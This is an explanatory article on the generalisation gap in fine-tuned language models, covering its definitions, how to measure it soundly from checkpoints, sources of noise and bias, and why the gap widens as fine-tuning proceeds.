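# The Generalisation Gap of Fine-Tuned Language Models

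## What is the generalisation gap?

The generalisation gap is the difference between a machine-learning model's performance on the examples it learned from and its performance on new examples of the same kind. The idea is older than language models and applies to any system that learns from data. It is important in fine-tuning because the examples are often few and the model is large enough to memorise many of them.

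A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples suited to a particular task or behaviour, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", or mathematics questions with worked answers. The model usually goes through this set several times, and each pass is called an epoch. By the end, it tends to do better on the fine-tuning examples than on similar examples it has not seen. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three fairly small language models on six classification tasks, with five runs for each pairing of model and task. After ten epochs, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher on the training examples than on unseen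 ones.

### Held-out data, accuracy and loss

To measure the generalisation gap, a developer has to keep some examples out of training, usually by splitting the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions of the model, for example to choose a learning rate (the size of each training step) or decide when to stop training. The developer uses the test set only at the end, to get the figure for the final report. "Held-out" data includes both the validation and test sets.

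The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) explains why models need testing on new data by comparing two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. One memorises every past answer and scores 100% on any repeated question. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and scores 90% on old and new questions alike. The memoriser does better if the exam reuses old questions, and only new questions can show that she may have learned nothing else.

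Accuracy is the share of examples that the model answers correctly. Loss is the quantity that training minimises. For language models it is normally the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the correct answer. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private data, uses this definition. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum before averaging, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Unlike accuracy, loss therefore depends on how confident the model is in the correct answer.

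Training logs may also show token accuracy, the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly when it is given the correct answer up to that point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, distinguishes this from accuracy on answers the model writes unaided, because token accuracy tends to look high. From here on, "accuracy" means the share of whole answers that are correct.

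### The true gap and the measured gap

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the standard definition in terms of loss. Take a model *f* and a training set *S* of *n* examples. The empirical risk R_S[*f*] is the model's average loss over those *n* examples. The risk R[*f*] is its expected loss on an example drawn at random from the whole distribution that the training examples came from. The generalisation gap is then

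Δ(*f*) = R[*f*] − R_S[*f*].

Nobody can compute R[*f*] exactly, since that would take an endless supply of labelled examples. What a developer can do is average the loss over a finite held-out set and put that in its place. So there are two gaps, a true one that no one observes and a measured one that estimates it, and each comes in an accuracy version and a loss version:

- true accuracy gap = training accuracy − population accuracy
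- measured accuracy gap = training accuracy − held-out accuracy
- true loss gap = population loss − training loss
- measured loss gap = held-out loss − training loss

"Population" here means the whole distribution. The measured gap differs from the true gap by however much easier or harder the held-out set is than the population, a difference due to sampling noise.

The order of subtraction differs between accuracy and loss because higher accuracy is better and higher loss is worse, so a positive gap always means that the model does worse on unseen examples. Li and colleagues use the same convention. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so readers comparing texts should check the sign first.

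The accuracy gap and the loss gap need not move together. Suppose a model becomes more confident in all its answers without changing any of them. Its accuracy on both sets stays the same, but its loss falls on the examples it gets right and rises on those it gets wrong. Since the wrong ones are mostly in the held-out set, the loss gap widens. Li and colleagues saw something close to this when they fine-tuned an image network on artificial data. After the held-out loss reached its minimum, it climbed from 0.900 to 2.555, while held-out accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.3%.

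### Why the training score comes out too high

A gap is to be expected even if nothing has gone wrong, because training selects a model for its success on one particular set of examples. If a hundred people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best of them will almost certainly get at least eight right. On ten new questions, that person's expected score is five. The expected score is lower because the person was chosen for a lucky first result, not because they got worse.

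Fine-tuning is a far more thorough search of the same kind. Each step adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training examples. Some of that adjustment captures the task, and some captures accidental features of those examples. In statistical terms, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the training error is a biased estimate of the error on the population because the training examples shaped the model. Scoring the model on held-out examples, which played no part in shaping it, is an ordinary problem of estimating an average. A milder form of the bias affects a validation set once a developer has used it to pick the best of many versions, which is why a separate test set is used.

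Hardt and Recht show how large the bias can get by describing an experiment with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. With the correct labels, the network reaches 100% accuracy on its training images and 86–89% on test images. The experimenters replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn. Training still drove the loss on those images to zero, but the test error went to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The same procedure can thus produce a gap of 11–14 points or one of about 90, and you can't tell which from the training score alone.

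Learning theory tries to bound the gap by asking how flexible the model is. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove a bound of this type for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model *f* in a class *F* satisfies

R(*f*) ≤ R_S(*f*) + 2·Rad(*F*) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

The last term accounts for the finite sample. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is just under 0.04, and it would be the only extra term for a single model fixed in advance. The middle term accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data. Rad(*F*), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can match random noise. If the class can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels, its complexity is one half, so the middle term becomes 1 and the bound no longer excludes any error rate. Bandeira and colleagues note that the bound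 is often vacuous in this way for large neural networks, although such networks can generalise very well.

### Overfitting, underfitting and the other term

The table gives invented figures for one model at three points in its fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 61% | 60% | 1 |
| Middle | 88% | 81% | 7 |
| Late | 99% | 76% | 23 |

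The early checkpoint underfits, doing poorly on both sets because it has not yet learned enough. Between the middle and late checkpoints the model overfits, meaning that fitting the training examples more closely makes held-out performance worse. Zhang and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. That definition would already apply to the middle checkpoint, the best of the three. They add that overfitting in this sense is not always bad, and that the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents low error on new data.

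Rearranging the definition of the measured gap gives

held-out accuracy = training accuracy − gap.

For loss, the corresponding identity is held-out loss = training loss + gap. Hardt and Recht call their version tautological yet important. It follows directly from the definition, but it makes clear that held-out performance depends on training performance as well as the gap. A gap of 5 points is compatible with 95% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new examples, or with 55% and 50%.

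Over any stretch of training, the change in held-out accuracy likewise equals the change in training accuracy minus the change in the gap. In the first stretch in the table, training accuracy rises 27 points and the gap widens by 6, so held-out accuracy rises 21 points. In the second, training accuracy rises 11 points and the gap widens by 16, so held-out accuracy falls 5 points. A widening gap is therefore harmless as long as training accuracy rises faster than the gap does, and overfitting in the strict sense starts when it no longer does.

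The gap alone is enough to rank models by held-out accuracy when every model gets 100% on its training set, because the gap then equals the held-out error rate. Hardt and Recht report four versions of the CIFAR-10 network, with and without two standard methods for reducing overfitting, and all four fit their training images perfectly. Their test accuracies were 89.31%, 89.05%, 86.03% and 85.75%, so their gaps were 10.69, 10.95, 13.97 and 14.25 points.

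### Other things that go by the same name

*Generalisation error* usually means the error on the population, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' usage. But Hardt and Recht note that it is sometimes a synonym for the gap, as is *excess risk*. In statistics, excess risk more often means how far a model's expected loss lies above that of the best available predictor. The three quantities can differ widely. If a model errs on 30% of both its training examples and the population, and the best available predictor errs on 10% of the population, the model has a generalisation error of 30%, a gap of zero and an excess risk of 20 percentage points.

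The drop between two test sets is a different quantity, because it does not involve the training score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues split the drop into the effect of years of tuning against the old test set, the effect of systematic differences between old and new images, and sampling error. They used "generalization gap" only for the sampling error, which with 10,000 images is about one point at most, at 95% confidence. They attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

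Recent work on fine-tuning also uses the term in another sense. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), on training models for deductive reasoning, defines the gap as accuracy at the difficulty levels covered in training minus accuracy at higher levels. This measures distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training examples and those the model is given later. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) more helpfully separates the two senses, using "in-distribution generalization gap" for new examples of the same kind and "extrapolation gap" for examples of a different kind.

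Finally, in papers from around 2017 the phrase often refers to an effect of batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) used "generalization gap" for the drop in held-out performance, up to 5% in its experiments, when a network trains with large batches instead of small ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) used the term the same way. This gap is between two models' performance on unseen data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments found that the drop came from the smaller number of weight updates with large batches, and removed it by adjusting that number.

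### What people infer from a small gap

In fine-tuning, a gap between training and held-out accuracy is a standard warning sign of overfitting. In a typical case, *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) fine-tuned three multilingual models to classify indirect answers to questions. Training accuracies were 48.1–72.3%, validation accuracies were 40.1–62.4%, and the gaps ranged from 2.2 to 12.4 percentage points. The paper uses the size of the gap as a measure of the degree of overfitting.

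There are good reasons to judge how well a model generalises by its gap. What the model has learned about the task should help it on new examples as much as on old ones, while what it has memorised should help only on the old ones, so the gap seems to measure directly how much of its success will not carry over. In classical theory, simple models with plenty of data do have small gaps. Among models with equal training accuracy, the one with the smallest gap must also have the best held-out score, because the held-out score is the training score minus the gap. A modest inference is that when the gap is small, the training score is a fair forecast of the score on new data. The stronger inference, which guides decisions, is that a model with a small gap will generalise well, and that the better of two fine-tuned models is the one with the smaller gap.

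## How is the gap measured in a fine-tuned language model?

Fine-tuning software prints training and validation figures side by side during a run, so the quickest way to get a gap is to subtract one from the other. The result is often misleading, because the two figures describe the model at different moments and sometimes count different things. A sound measurement takes one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at a single point in training, and gives it the same test on two sets of examples:

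1. Pick a random sample of the training examples and keep the same sample for every checkpoint.
2. Load the checkpoint in evaluation mode and record its accuracy on that sample. Evaluation mode switches off the disturbances that training adds on purpose, chiefly dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step.
3. Run the same checkpoint on the held-out examples, with the same prompt, the same way of producing answers and the same grader.
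4. Subtract the held-out accuracy from the training accuracy.

A sample of the training set is usually enough to estimate the training score, because training sets tend to be much larger than held-out sets. The sampled examples have to stay in the training data, since removing them would turn them into held-out examples. Li and colleagues scored a fixed 10% of each training set, with the classes in their original proportions, and kept training on those examples. For the held-out score, they used the whole official validation set.

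### Why the training log gives a different number

The official FAQ for Keras, a popular library for training neural networks, explains why training loss can be much higher than test loss. The displayed training loss is an average over all the batches in the epoch, and the model changes between batches. Keras computes the test loss using the weights from the end of the epoch. It also applies dropout and adds penalties on large weights only when computing the training loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a common tool for fine-tuning language models, averages training loss over a shorter period, the steps in the current logging interval, but the model still changes during that interval.

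All of this usually makes training performance look worse than it is, so the measured gap is too small. Suppose accuracy on the training examples rises steadily from 60% to 80% over an epoch, and held-out accuracy at the end is 75%. The logged training accuracy averages about 70%, which gives a gap of −5 points. The final checkpoint gets 80% of the training examples right, so its actual gap is +5 points.

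During the first epoch, the log records performance on examples that the model has not trained on yet, because the program scores each batch before updating the weights on it. These scores are close to the held-out score of a slightly earlier version of the model. If the run lasts only one epoch, the log therefore cannot be used to measure the gap.

For the loss gap to be meaningful, the training and held-out losses must also cover the same kinds of tokens and be averaged in the same way. When prompts and answers are in separate fields, the Hugging Face trainer counts only the answer tokens by default, so its loss is not comparable to a held-out loss that includes the prompts. The trainer also averages over tokens, whereas *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* divides each example's loss by its length and then averages over examples. For a 10-token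 answer with a mean loss of 0.2 per token and a 90-token answer with a mean loss of 1.0, averaging over examples gives 0.6 and averaging over tokens gives 0.92.

### What counts as a correct answer

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so its accuracy is easy to compute, but the developer of a model that writes text has to choose what to measure.

Token accuracy is the easiest measure to use because training software such as Hugging Face's trainer already computes it. However, it measures agreement with the reference text, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) includes several solutions that a fine-tuned model wrote for a training problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. One reaches the correct total of 72 but is worded differently from the reference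 solution. A gap in token accuracy therefore partly reflects differences in wording, and a model that has memorised its training solutions will have a large gap even if it can solve new problems.

Another method is to compare probabilities without having the model write anything. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions: compute the model's probability for each option and take the most probable one as its answer. It also describes a variant that uses only the likelihood of the correct answer. This variant gives a loss gap but no accuracy.

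Multiple-choice questions let a model raise its score by guessing, which also shrinks the measured gap. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of its training questions and 70% of the held-out ones, and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It will score 92.5% and 77.5% on average, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point gap.

Question format can have a large effect on scores. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on up to 150 news questions each from a single day, with and without answer options. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which of three AI judges graded the answers. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that the rankings of several models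 changed on two harder academic tests. It also found that models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. If users will ask a fine-tuned model to write its answers, it is safer to measure the gap on written answers.

### Sampling and grading

A model that generates text can answer the same question differently each time. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature zero (greedy decoding) the model always picks the most probable token. Kang and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.8 and measured the average accuracy of the final answers on both training and test questions.

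Temperature can change the gap a great deal. For example, a model might give the right answer to each true-or-false question a probability of 0.95 if the question was in its training set and 0.60 if it was not. With sampling at temperature 1, the expected accuracies are 95% and 60%, so the gap is 35 points. With greedy decoding, the model always chooses the right answer, so both accuracies are 100% and the gap is zero. Both gaps are correct, but the one to report is the gap at the temperature at which the model will be used.

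Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, because doing so can bias them. He recommends asking each question several times instead. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. However many answers are used, the cut can't exceed two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. For multiple-choice tests that need no written reasoning, he recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score, which achieves the largest possible reduction in one pass.

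Then a program has to grade the answers, and most graders begin with a rule that looks for the answer in a fixed place or form. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) counts a multiple-choice response as wrong if the program cannot extract a letter from it. For mathematics, the study also uses another language model to check the answers that the rule did not accept. The choice of grader can greatly change the scores. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Under a standard rule-based grader, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% and its base model 88.8%. Under a more tolerant grader, they scored 84.4% and 85.2%, which reduced the fine-tuned model's deficit from 10.8 points to 0.8.

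A strict grader's mistakes may not cancel when held-out accuracy is subtracted from training accuracy. A model that has memorised its training solutions also reproduces their formatting, so the grader accepts them, but its answers to new questions vary more in form. Suppose the model is right on 95% of training questions and 85% of held-out ones, and an exact-match grader rejects 8% of the correct held-out answers because they read "1,200" instead of "1200". Measured held-out accuracy drops to 78.2%, so the measured gap is nearly 17 points instead of 10. A simple precaution is to report how many answers in each set the grader could not parse.

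Published training accuracies are hard to compare for these reasons. Li and colleagues report the share of correct labels on a fixed sample, from models with dropout set to zero throughout. Kang and colleagues report the share of sampled solutions that end in the right number. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) taught models new facts, using direct recall of those facts as the training measure and accuracy on tasks that require reasoning with them as the test measure. Recall was nearly perfect within a few epochs, while accuracy on questions that chain facts together lagged far behind. That difference is informative, but it is not a generalisation gap in the sense used so far, because reasoning with facts is a harder kind of task than recalling them.

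### How much of the gap is noise

Both accuracies come from a limited number of examples, so the gap has a margin of error. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share, roughly the typical size of the error due to the draw, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a difference between two scores on separate sets of questions, the squares of the standard errors add. With T for the training sample and H for the held-out set,

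SE(gap) = √( *p*_T(1 − *p*_T)/*n*_T + *p*_H(1 − *p*_H)/*n*_H ).

A model that scores 95% on 1,000 training examples and 80% on 500 held-out examples has a gap of 15 points. The estimated variance is 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.0000475 for the training accuracy and 0.80 × 0.20 / 500 = 0.00032 for the held-out accuracy. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, about 0.019, or 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 3.8 points, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 19 points.

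Most of the uncertainty comes from the held-out set, which is smaller and has an accuracy closer to 50%. Scoring 10,000 training examples instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 1.9 points to 1.8, while doubling the held-out set to 1,000 would lower it to 1.4. Narrowing the interval to one point each way would take over 6,000 held-out questions, even if the training accuracy were known exactly. Scoring the whole training set with greedy decoding gives that exact accuracy and removes the training term from the standard error.

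The formula is valid only if the questions are independent. Often they are not, for instance when a set contains many questions about each document. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for one of Anthropic's models was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

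### Comparing two fine-tuned models

To find which of two models does better on new data, researchers should test both on the same held-out questions. Suppose model A gets 80% of 500 questions right and model B gets 83%. If each had its own set of 500, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a 3-point lead would be weak evidence that B is better. If they share one set, only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which is better. Say B alone is right on 25 questions and A alone on 10. The lead is still 3 points, but its standard error falls to about 1.2, so chance would not easily explain it.

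Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examines how large a difference must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Two models of middling ability must differ by about 11 points if they answer separate sets of 164 problems, but 8 points are enough if they answer the same ones. Collecting several answers per question as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Published rankings often skip such tests. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight differences between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

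Wang also warns against judging noise by how smooth a training curve looks. Every point on the curve is measured on the same held-out questions, so the curve can be steady even if those questions happen to be easier than average. The curve shows how much the model's answers fluctuate from step to step, but not the error from the choice of questions.

The training run also adds noise. The random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so a different seed produces a different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. On 1,000 Greek questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change they had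 made to the data or the recipe. In the run that scored 68.7%, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of the drop.

From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a reliable comparison would take about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. They had the resources for neither. They ran only three, and one bad run accounts for nearly all the spread, but others have found similar variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on a range of language-understanding tasks and reports variances of 12 to 13 on two of them, or standard deviations of about 3.5 points.

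The gap is best computed separately for each run, because a bad run may lower both accuracies equally and leave the gap unchanged, or lower only one. Three runs with gaps of 12, 15 and 21 points have a mean gap of 16. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that mean extends about 11 points either side, and it doesn't include the error from the held-out questions, which all three runs share.

### When the two splits differ from the start

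The subtraction also works only if the training and held-out examples were equally hard before fine-tuning. A random split makes this true on average, but many splits aren't random. The validation option in Keras takes the last part of the data without shuffling, so if a file is ordered by date, topic or difficulty, the training and validation sets will contain different kinds of examples. Benchmark publishers also sometimes collect their test sets separately from the training data.

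A direct check is to score the base model, the one the developer started from, on both splits. Neither set has yet served for fine-tuning, so any difference between the two scores reflects the examples, apart from noise. Simple arithmetic then removes it:

corrected gap = (gap after fine-tuning) − (gap of the base model).

Rearranged, this is the model's gain on the training examples minus its gain on the held-out examples. The table gives two invented cases.

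| Case | Base model, training / held-out | Fine-tuned, training / held-out | Gap after fine-tuning | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training set | 48% / 40% | 90% / 78% | 12 | 4 |
| Easier held-out set | 50% / 62% | 81% / 84% | −3 | 9 |

In the first case, two-thirds of the gap existed before fine-tuning. The second case is more misleading, because the model gained 31 points on the examples it trained on and only 22 on the others, yet the negative gap makes it look as if it has not overfitted at all.

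The corrected gap is noisier than the raw gap because it combines four scores instead of two. With 1,000 training and 500 held-out examples, its standard error in the first case could be as high as 3.4 points if the scores were independent, and a corrected gap of 4 would then be compatible with zero. The standard error should be somewhat lower in practice because both models answer the same questions. The correction can also mislead when the fine-tuned model's accuracy is near 100%. If the base model scores 50% on training examples and 40% on held-out ones, and fine-tuning raises these to 100% and 98%, the corrected gap is −8, only because training accuracy could rise by at most 50 points. It is best to report the base model's scores next to the raw gap, and to leave out the correction when the fine-tuned model is near 100%.

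Base models are also sensitive to prompt format. Munjal and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model 20 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 57% with a bare prompt and 74% when the prompt included worked examples. If a base model fails mainly because it doesn't understand the format, its scores on both splits will be low and close together, and they will be a poor guide to which split is harder. The base model may also have been trained on one of the splits during pretraining, and subtraction can't correct for this contamination.

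The loss gap can be estimated by comparing two models on the same examples. An appendix to *TRAP* considers a second model, trained in the same way on a separate draw of the same kind of data, and compares the two models' losses on the first model's training examples. Those examples are new to the second model, so its loss on them serves as held-out loss, and differences in difficulty cancel because both models are evaluated on the same text. The appendix proves that the difference in loss equals the generalisation gap on average over many draws of the data. The method requires a second fine-tuning run, and a single pair of models gives only a noisy estimate.

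## Why does the gap grow as training goes on?

Fine-tuning runs tend to follow the same course whatever the task. At first, accuracy rises on both training and held-out examples. Then held-out accuracy levels off while training accuracy keeps climbing until the model gets nearly every training example right, so the gap widens for most of the run.

In the 90 runs by Li and colleagues, the mean accuracy gap was already 12.4 points near epoch 2, about three-quarters of the 16.7 points it reached at epoch 10. The runs used RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3-base, two older models that process text but do not generate it, and Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-generating model adapted with LoRA.

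By the end, average training accuracy was above 99.8% on every task, but the gaps differed a great deal. These are averages over the 15 runs on each task:

| Task | What the model decides | Held-out accuracy | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 94.4% | 5.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same thing | 88.2% | 11.7 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 84.1% | 15.7 |
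| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes | 82.3% | 17.7 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 80.4% | 19.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 70.2% | 29.8 |

With training accuracy at its ceiling, the gap can't widen any further unless held-out accuracy falls.

### Shared structure first, narrow structure later

Li and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the order in which a model learns. A pretrained model already has internal features that are useful for many examples, which they call shared support. In film reviews, a feature that responds to praise helps with thousands of reviews, seen and unseen. Other features help with only a few examples, which they call narrow support. If a director's name occurs in two training reviews and both are negative, the model can lower its training loss by linking the name to "negative",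 but this does little for new reviews. Narrow support is called private if it helps only one example.

Shared support comes first because training averages over examples. For each example, the program computes a gradient, which records how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on that example. It then adjusts the weights using the average gradient over a batch. Adjustments that suit many examples remain after averaging, while those that suit only one example point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. If the latter are random with an average of zero, their typical size shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 64 cuts them to an eighth. Early updates therefore mostly teach the model what the examples have in common. Once it has learned that, most of the remaining training loss can fall only through narrow support.

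Li and colleagues put this into a small mathematical model. Let *A* be the remaining training loss that shared support can remove, and *B* the loss that only narrow support can remove. Both shrink exponentially, but *A* shrinks faster. The narrow share of what is left, λ = *B*/(*A* + *B*), must then rise. For each unit by which the training loss falls, the held-out loss falls by

(1 − λ)·τ_shared + λ·τ_narrow,

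where the two τ values state how much of each kind of learning carries over to unseen examples. The formula leaves out the effect of growing confidence, which needs separate treatment.

Suppose that *A* starts at 8 and shrinks at a rate of 1 per epoch, that *B* starts at 2 and shrinks at a rate of 0.2, and that the τ values are 0.9 and 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model behaves:

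| Point in training | *A* | *B* | Narrow share λ | Fall in held-out loss per unit fall in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Epoch 2 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

The loss gap widens whenever the last column is below 1, so here it widens from the start. Much of the gap opens in the first epochs because the training loss falls furthest then, even though that is also when learning carries over best to new examples. This may be why the 90 runs already had a gap of 12.4 points near epoch 2. By the formula, narrow learning raises held-out loss only if τ_narrow is negative, meaning that learning the peculiarities of the training examples makes the model's predictions on new ones worse.

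Nobody has measured *A*, *B* or the τ values in a real fine-tuning run, and Li and colleagues leave estimating the τ values to future work. Their experiments test the account's predictions.

### Experiments on artificial data

To test this directly, Li and colleagues needed to know which features were shared, so they generated 2,048 artificial examples in four classes and used about nine-tenths of them for training. Each example combined features common to its whole class, features common to large, medium or small groups within the class, and one private feature that no other example had. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on the training examples for 25 epochs. They varied the weight given to private features (the private share) and ran each setting five times.

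| Private share | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100.0% | 81.5% | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 65.5% | 33.1 |
| 0.7 | 98.4% | 45.7% | 52.7 |

Training accuracy barely changed, while the gap nearly tripled. The result follows partly from the design, because a feature that belongs to one example cannot help with another, and a larger share of such features leaves fewer for the network to reuse. But the network could still have failed to fit the examples with few reusable features. It fitted almost all of them, so it must have relied on features that were useless for new examples.

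Examples in a batch normally differ in how strongly they push each weight up or down. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept the direction of each example's push but set its strength to the batch average, which should make it harder for the model to fit individual examples. They applied this change for 150 updates, starting at five different stages of training, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. They did this for 12 combinations of batch size and private share.

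The median effect on the gap was only −0.5 points when the change began at the start of training, but −3.7 points when it began at 50% training accuracy, −7.3 at 75%, −11.8 at 87.5% and −4.9 at 93.75%. The account predicts a larger effect later in training, because the model depends on narrow support only then. Individual results varied widely. When the change began at 50%, the effect ranged from narrowing the gap by 17 points to widening it by 10.5, and each combination had only one run.

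Li and colleagues therefore repeated one setting, with a batch size of 16 and a start at 75% training accuracy, in five runs. The gap shrank in all five, by 4.46 points on average, but only because the models fit the training examples less well. Training accuracy ended 5.44 points lower than in the unaltered runs, and held-out accuracy ended 0.99 points lower.

This result fits the account, because the models mostly lost learning that did not carry over to held-out data. It doesn't prove that the change blocked narrow learning in particular. The altered models also learned the training set more slowly, and anything that slows learning late in training would hold back training accuracy more than held-out accuracy. A useful comparison would be to train unaltered models at a lower learning rate, chosen to give the same training accuracy.

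### What the gradient measures track

The account also implies that examples should depend increasingly on different weights as training proceeds, because the model fits them through different narrow features. Li and colleagues measured this with a fixed set of 128 training examples. At each checkpoint, they computed every example's gradient for a chosen group of weights in the last layers, took the absolute values and rescaled them to add up to 1. This gives each example a profile showing which of those weights its loss is most sensitive to. Their main measure, the dispersion, is the average squared distance of the profiles from their mean. With only two weights and two examples, the dispersion is 0 if both profiles are (0.5, 0.5), and 0.5 if one profile is (1, 0) and the other (0, 1).

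Within each of the 90 language runs, dispersion correlated positively with the accuracy gap, and the average correlation was 0.84. Any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, so Li and colleagues also removed the time trend. After they subtracted a straight line from both series, the average correlation was 0.77, and the correlation was still positive in 89 runs. When they removed a curved trend instead, the average was 0.44 to 0.47, and the correlation was positive in 79 to 82 runs. The correlation between one-epoch changes in the two quantities was 0.59. The shared upward trend therefore accounts for much of the raw correlation, but not all of it. Li and colleagues chose which layers to measure by looking for the strongest correlation on BoolQ, but the correlation was also positive in all 75 runs on the other tasks.

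The measure needs only training data, so it is attractive when held-out examples are scarce. But Li and colleagues compared it only with the accuracy gap and the loss gap, not with held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy can rise or fall while the gap widens, so a measure that tracks only the gap can't show whether the model is improving. In the five repeated runs of the previous experiment, dispersion was lower than in the unaltered runs in 12 of 15 comparisons. The gap was also narrower, but held-out accuracy was about a point lower on average.

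### Why the loss gap can widen while accuracy holds

A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If all the scores double, the label with the highest score stays the same, but its probability moves closer to 1. Training can therefore change the loss either by changing the scores relative to one another, which can change the prediction, or by scaling them all up, which leaves the prediction the same.

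Li and colleagues prove that the growth of the loss gap splits exactly into these two parts:

growth of loss gap = effect of relative scores + γ′·(Ω_train − Ω_held-out).

Here γ is the overall size of the scores and γ′ is the rate at which it grows. Ω is the correct label's score minus the probability-weighted average score of all labels, with this difference divided by γ and averaged over a set of examples. Ω is usually higher on the training set, where the correct label almost always has the highest score. When this is so and the scores are growing, the term with γ′ is positive and widens the loss gap, even if no prediction changes.

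The smallest case has two labels, one training example that the model gets right, and one held-out example that it gets wrong. At first, the correct label scores 1 higher than the other label in the training example and 1 lower in the held-out one. Then the model multiplies all its scores by 2, and later by 4.

| Scores multiplied by | Probability of correct label, training / held-out | Loss, training / held-out | Loss gap |
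|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 1.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 2.13 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 4.02 | 4 |

Every prediction stays the same, so the accuracy gap does too. The loss gap quadruples, almost entirely because the model assigns a higher probability to its wrong answer.

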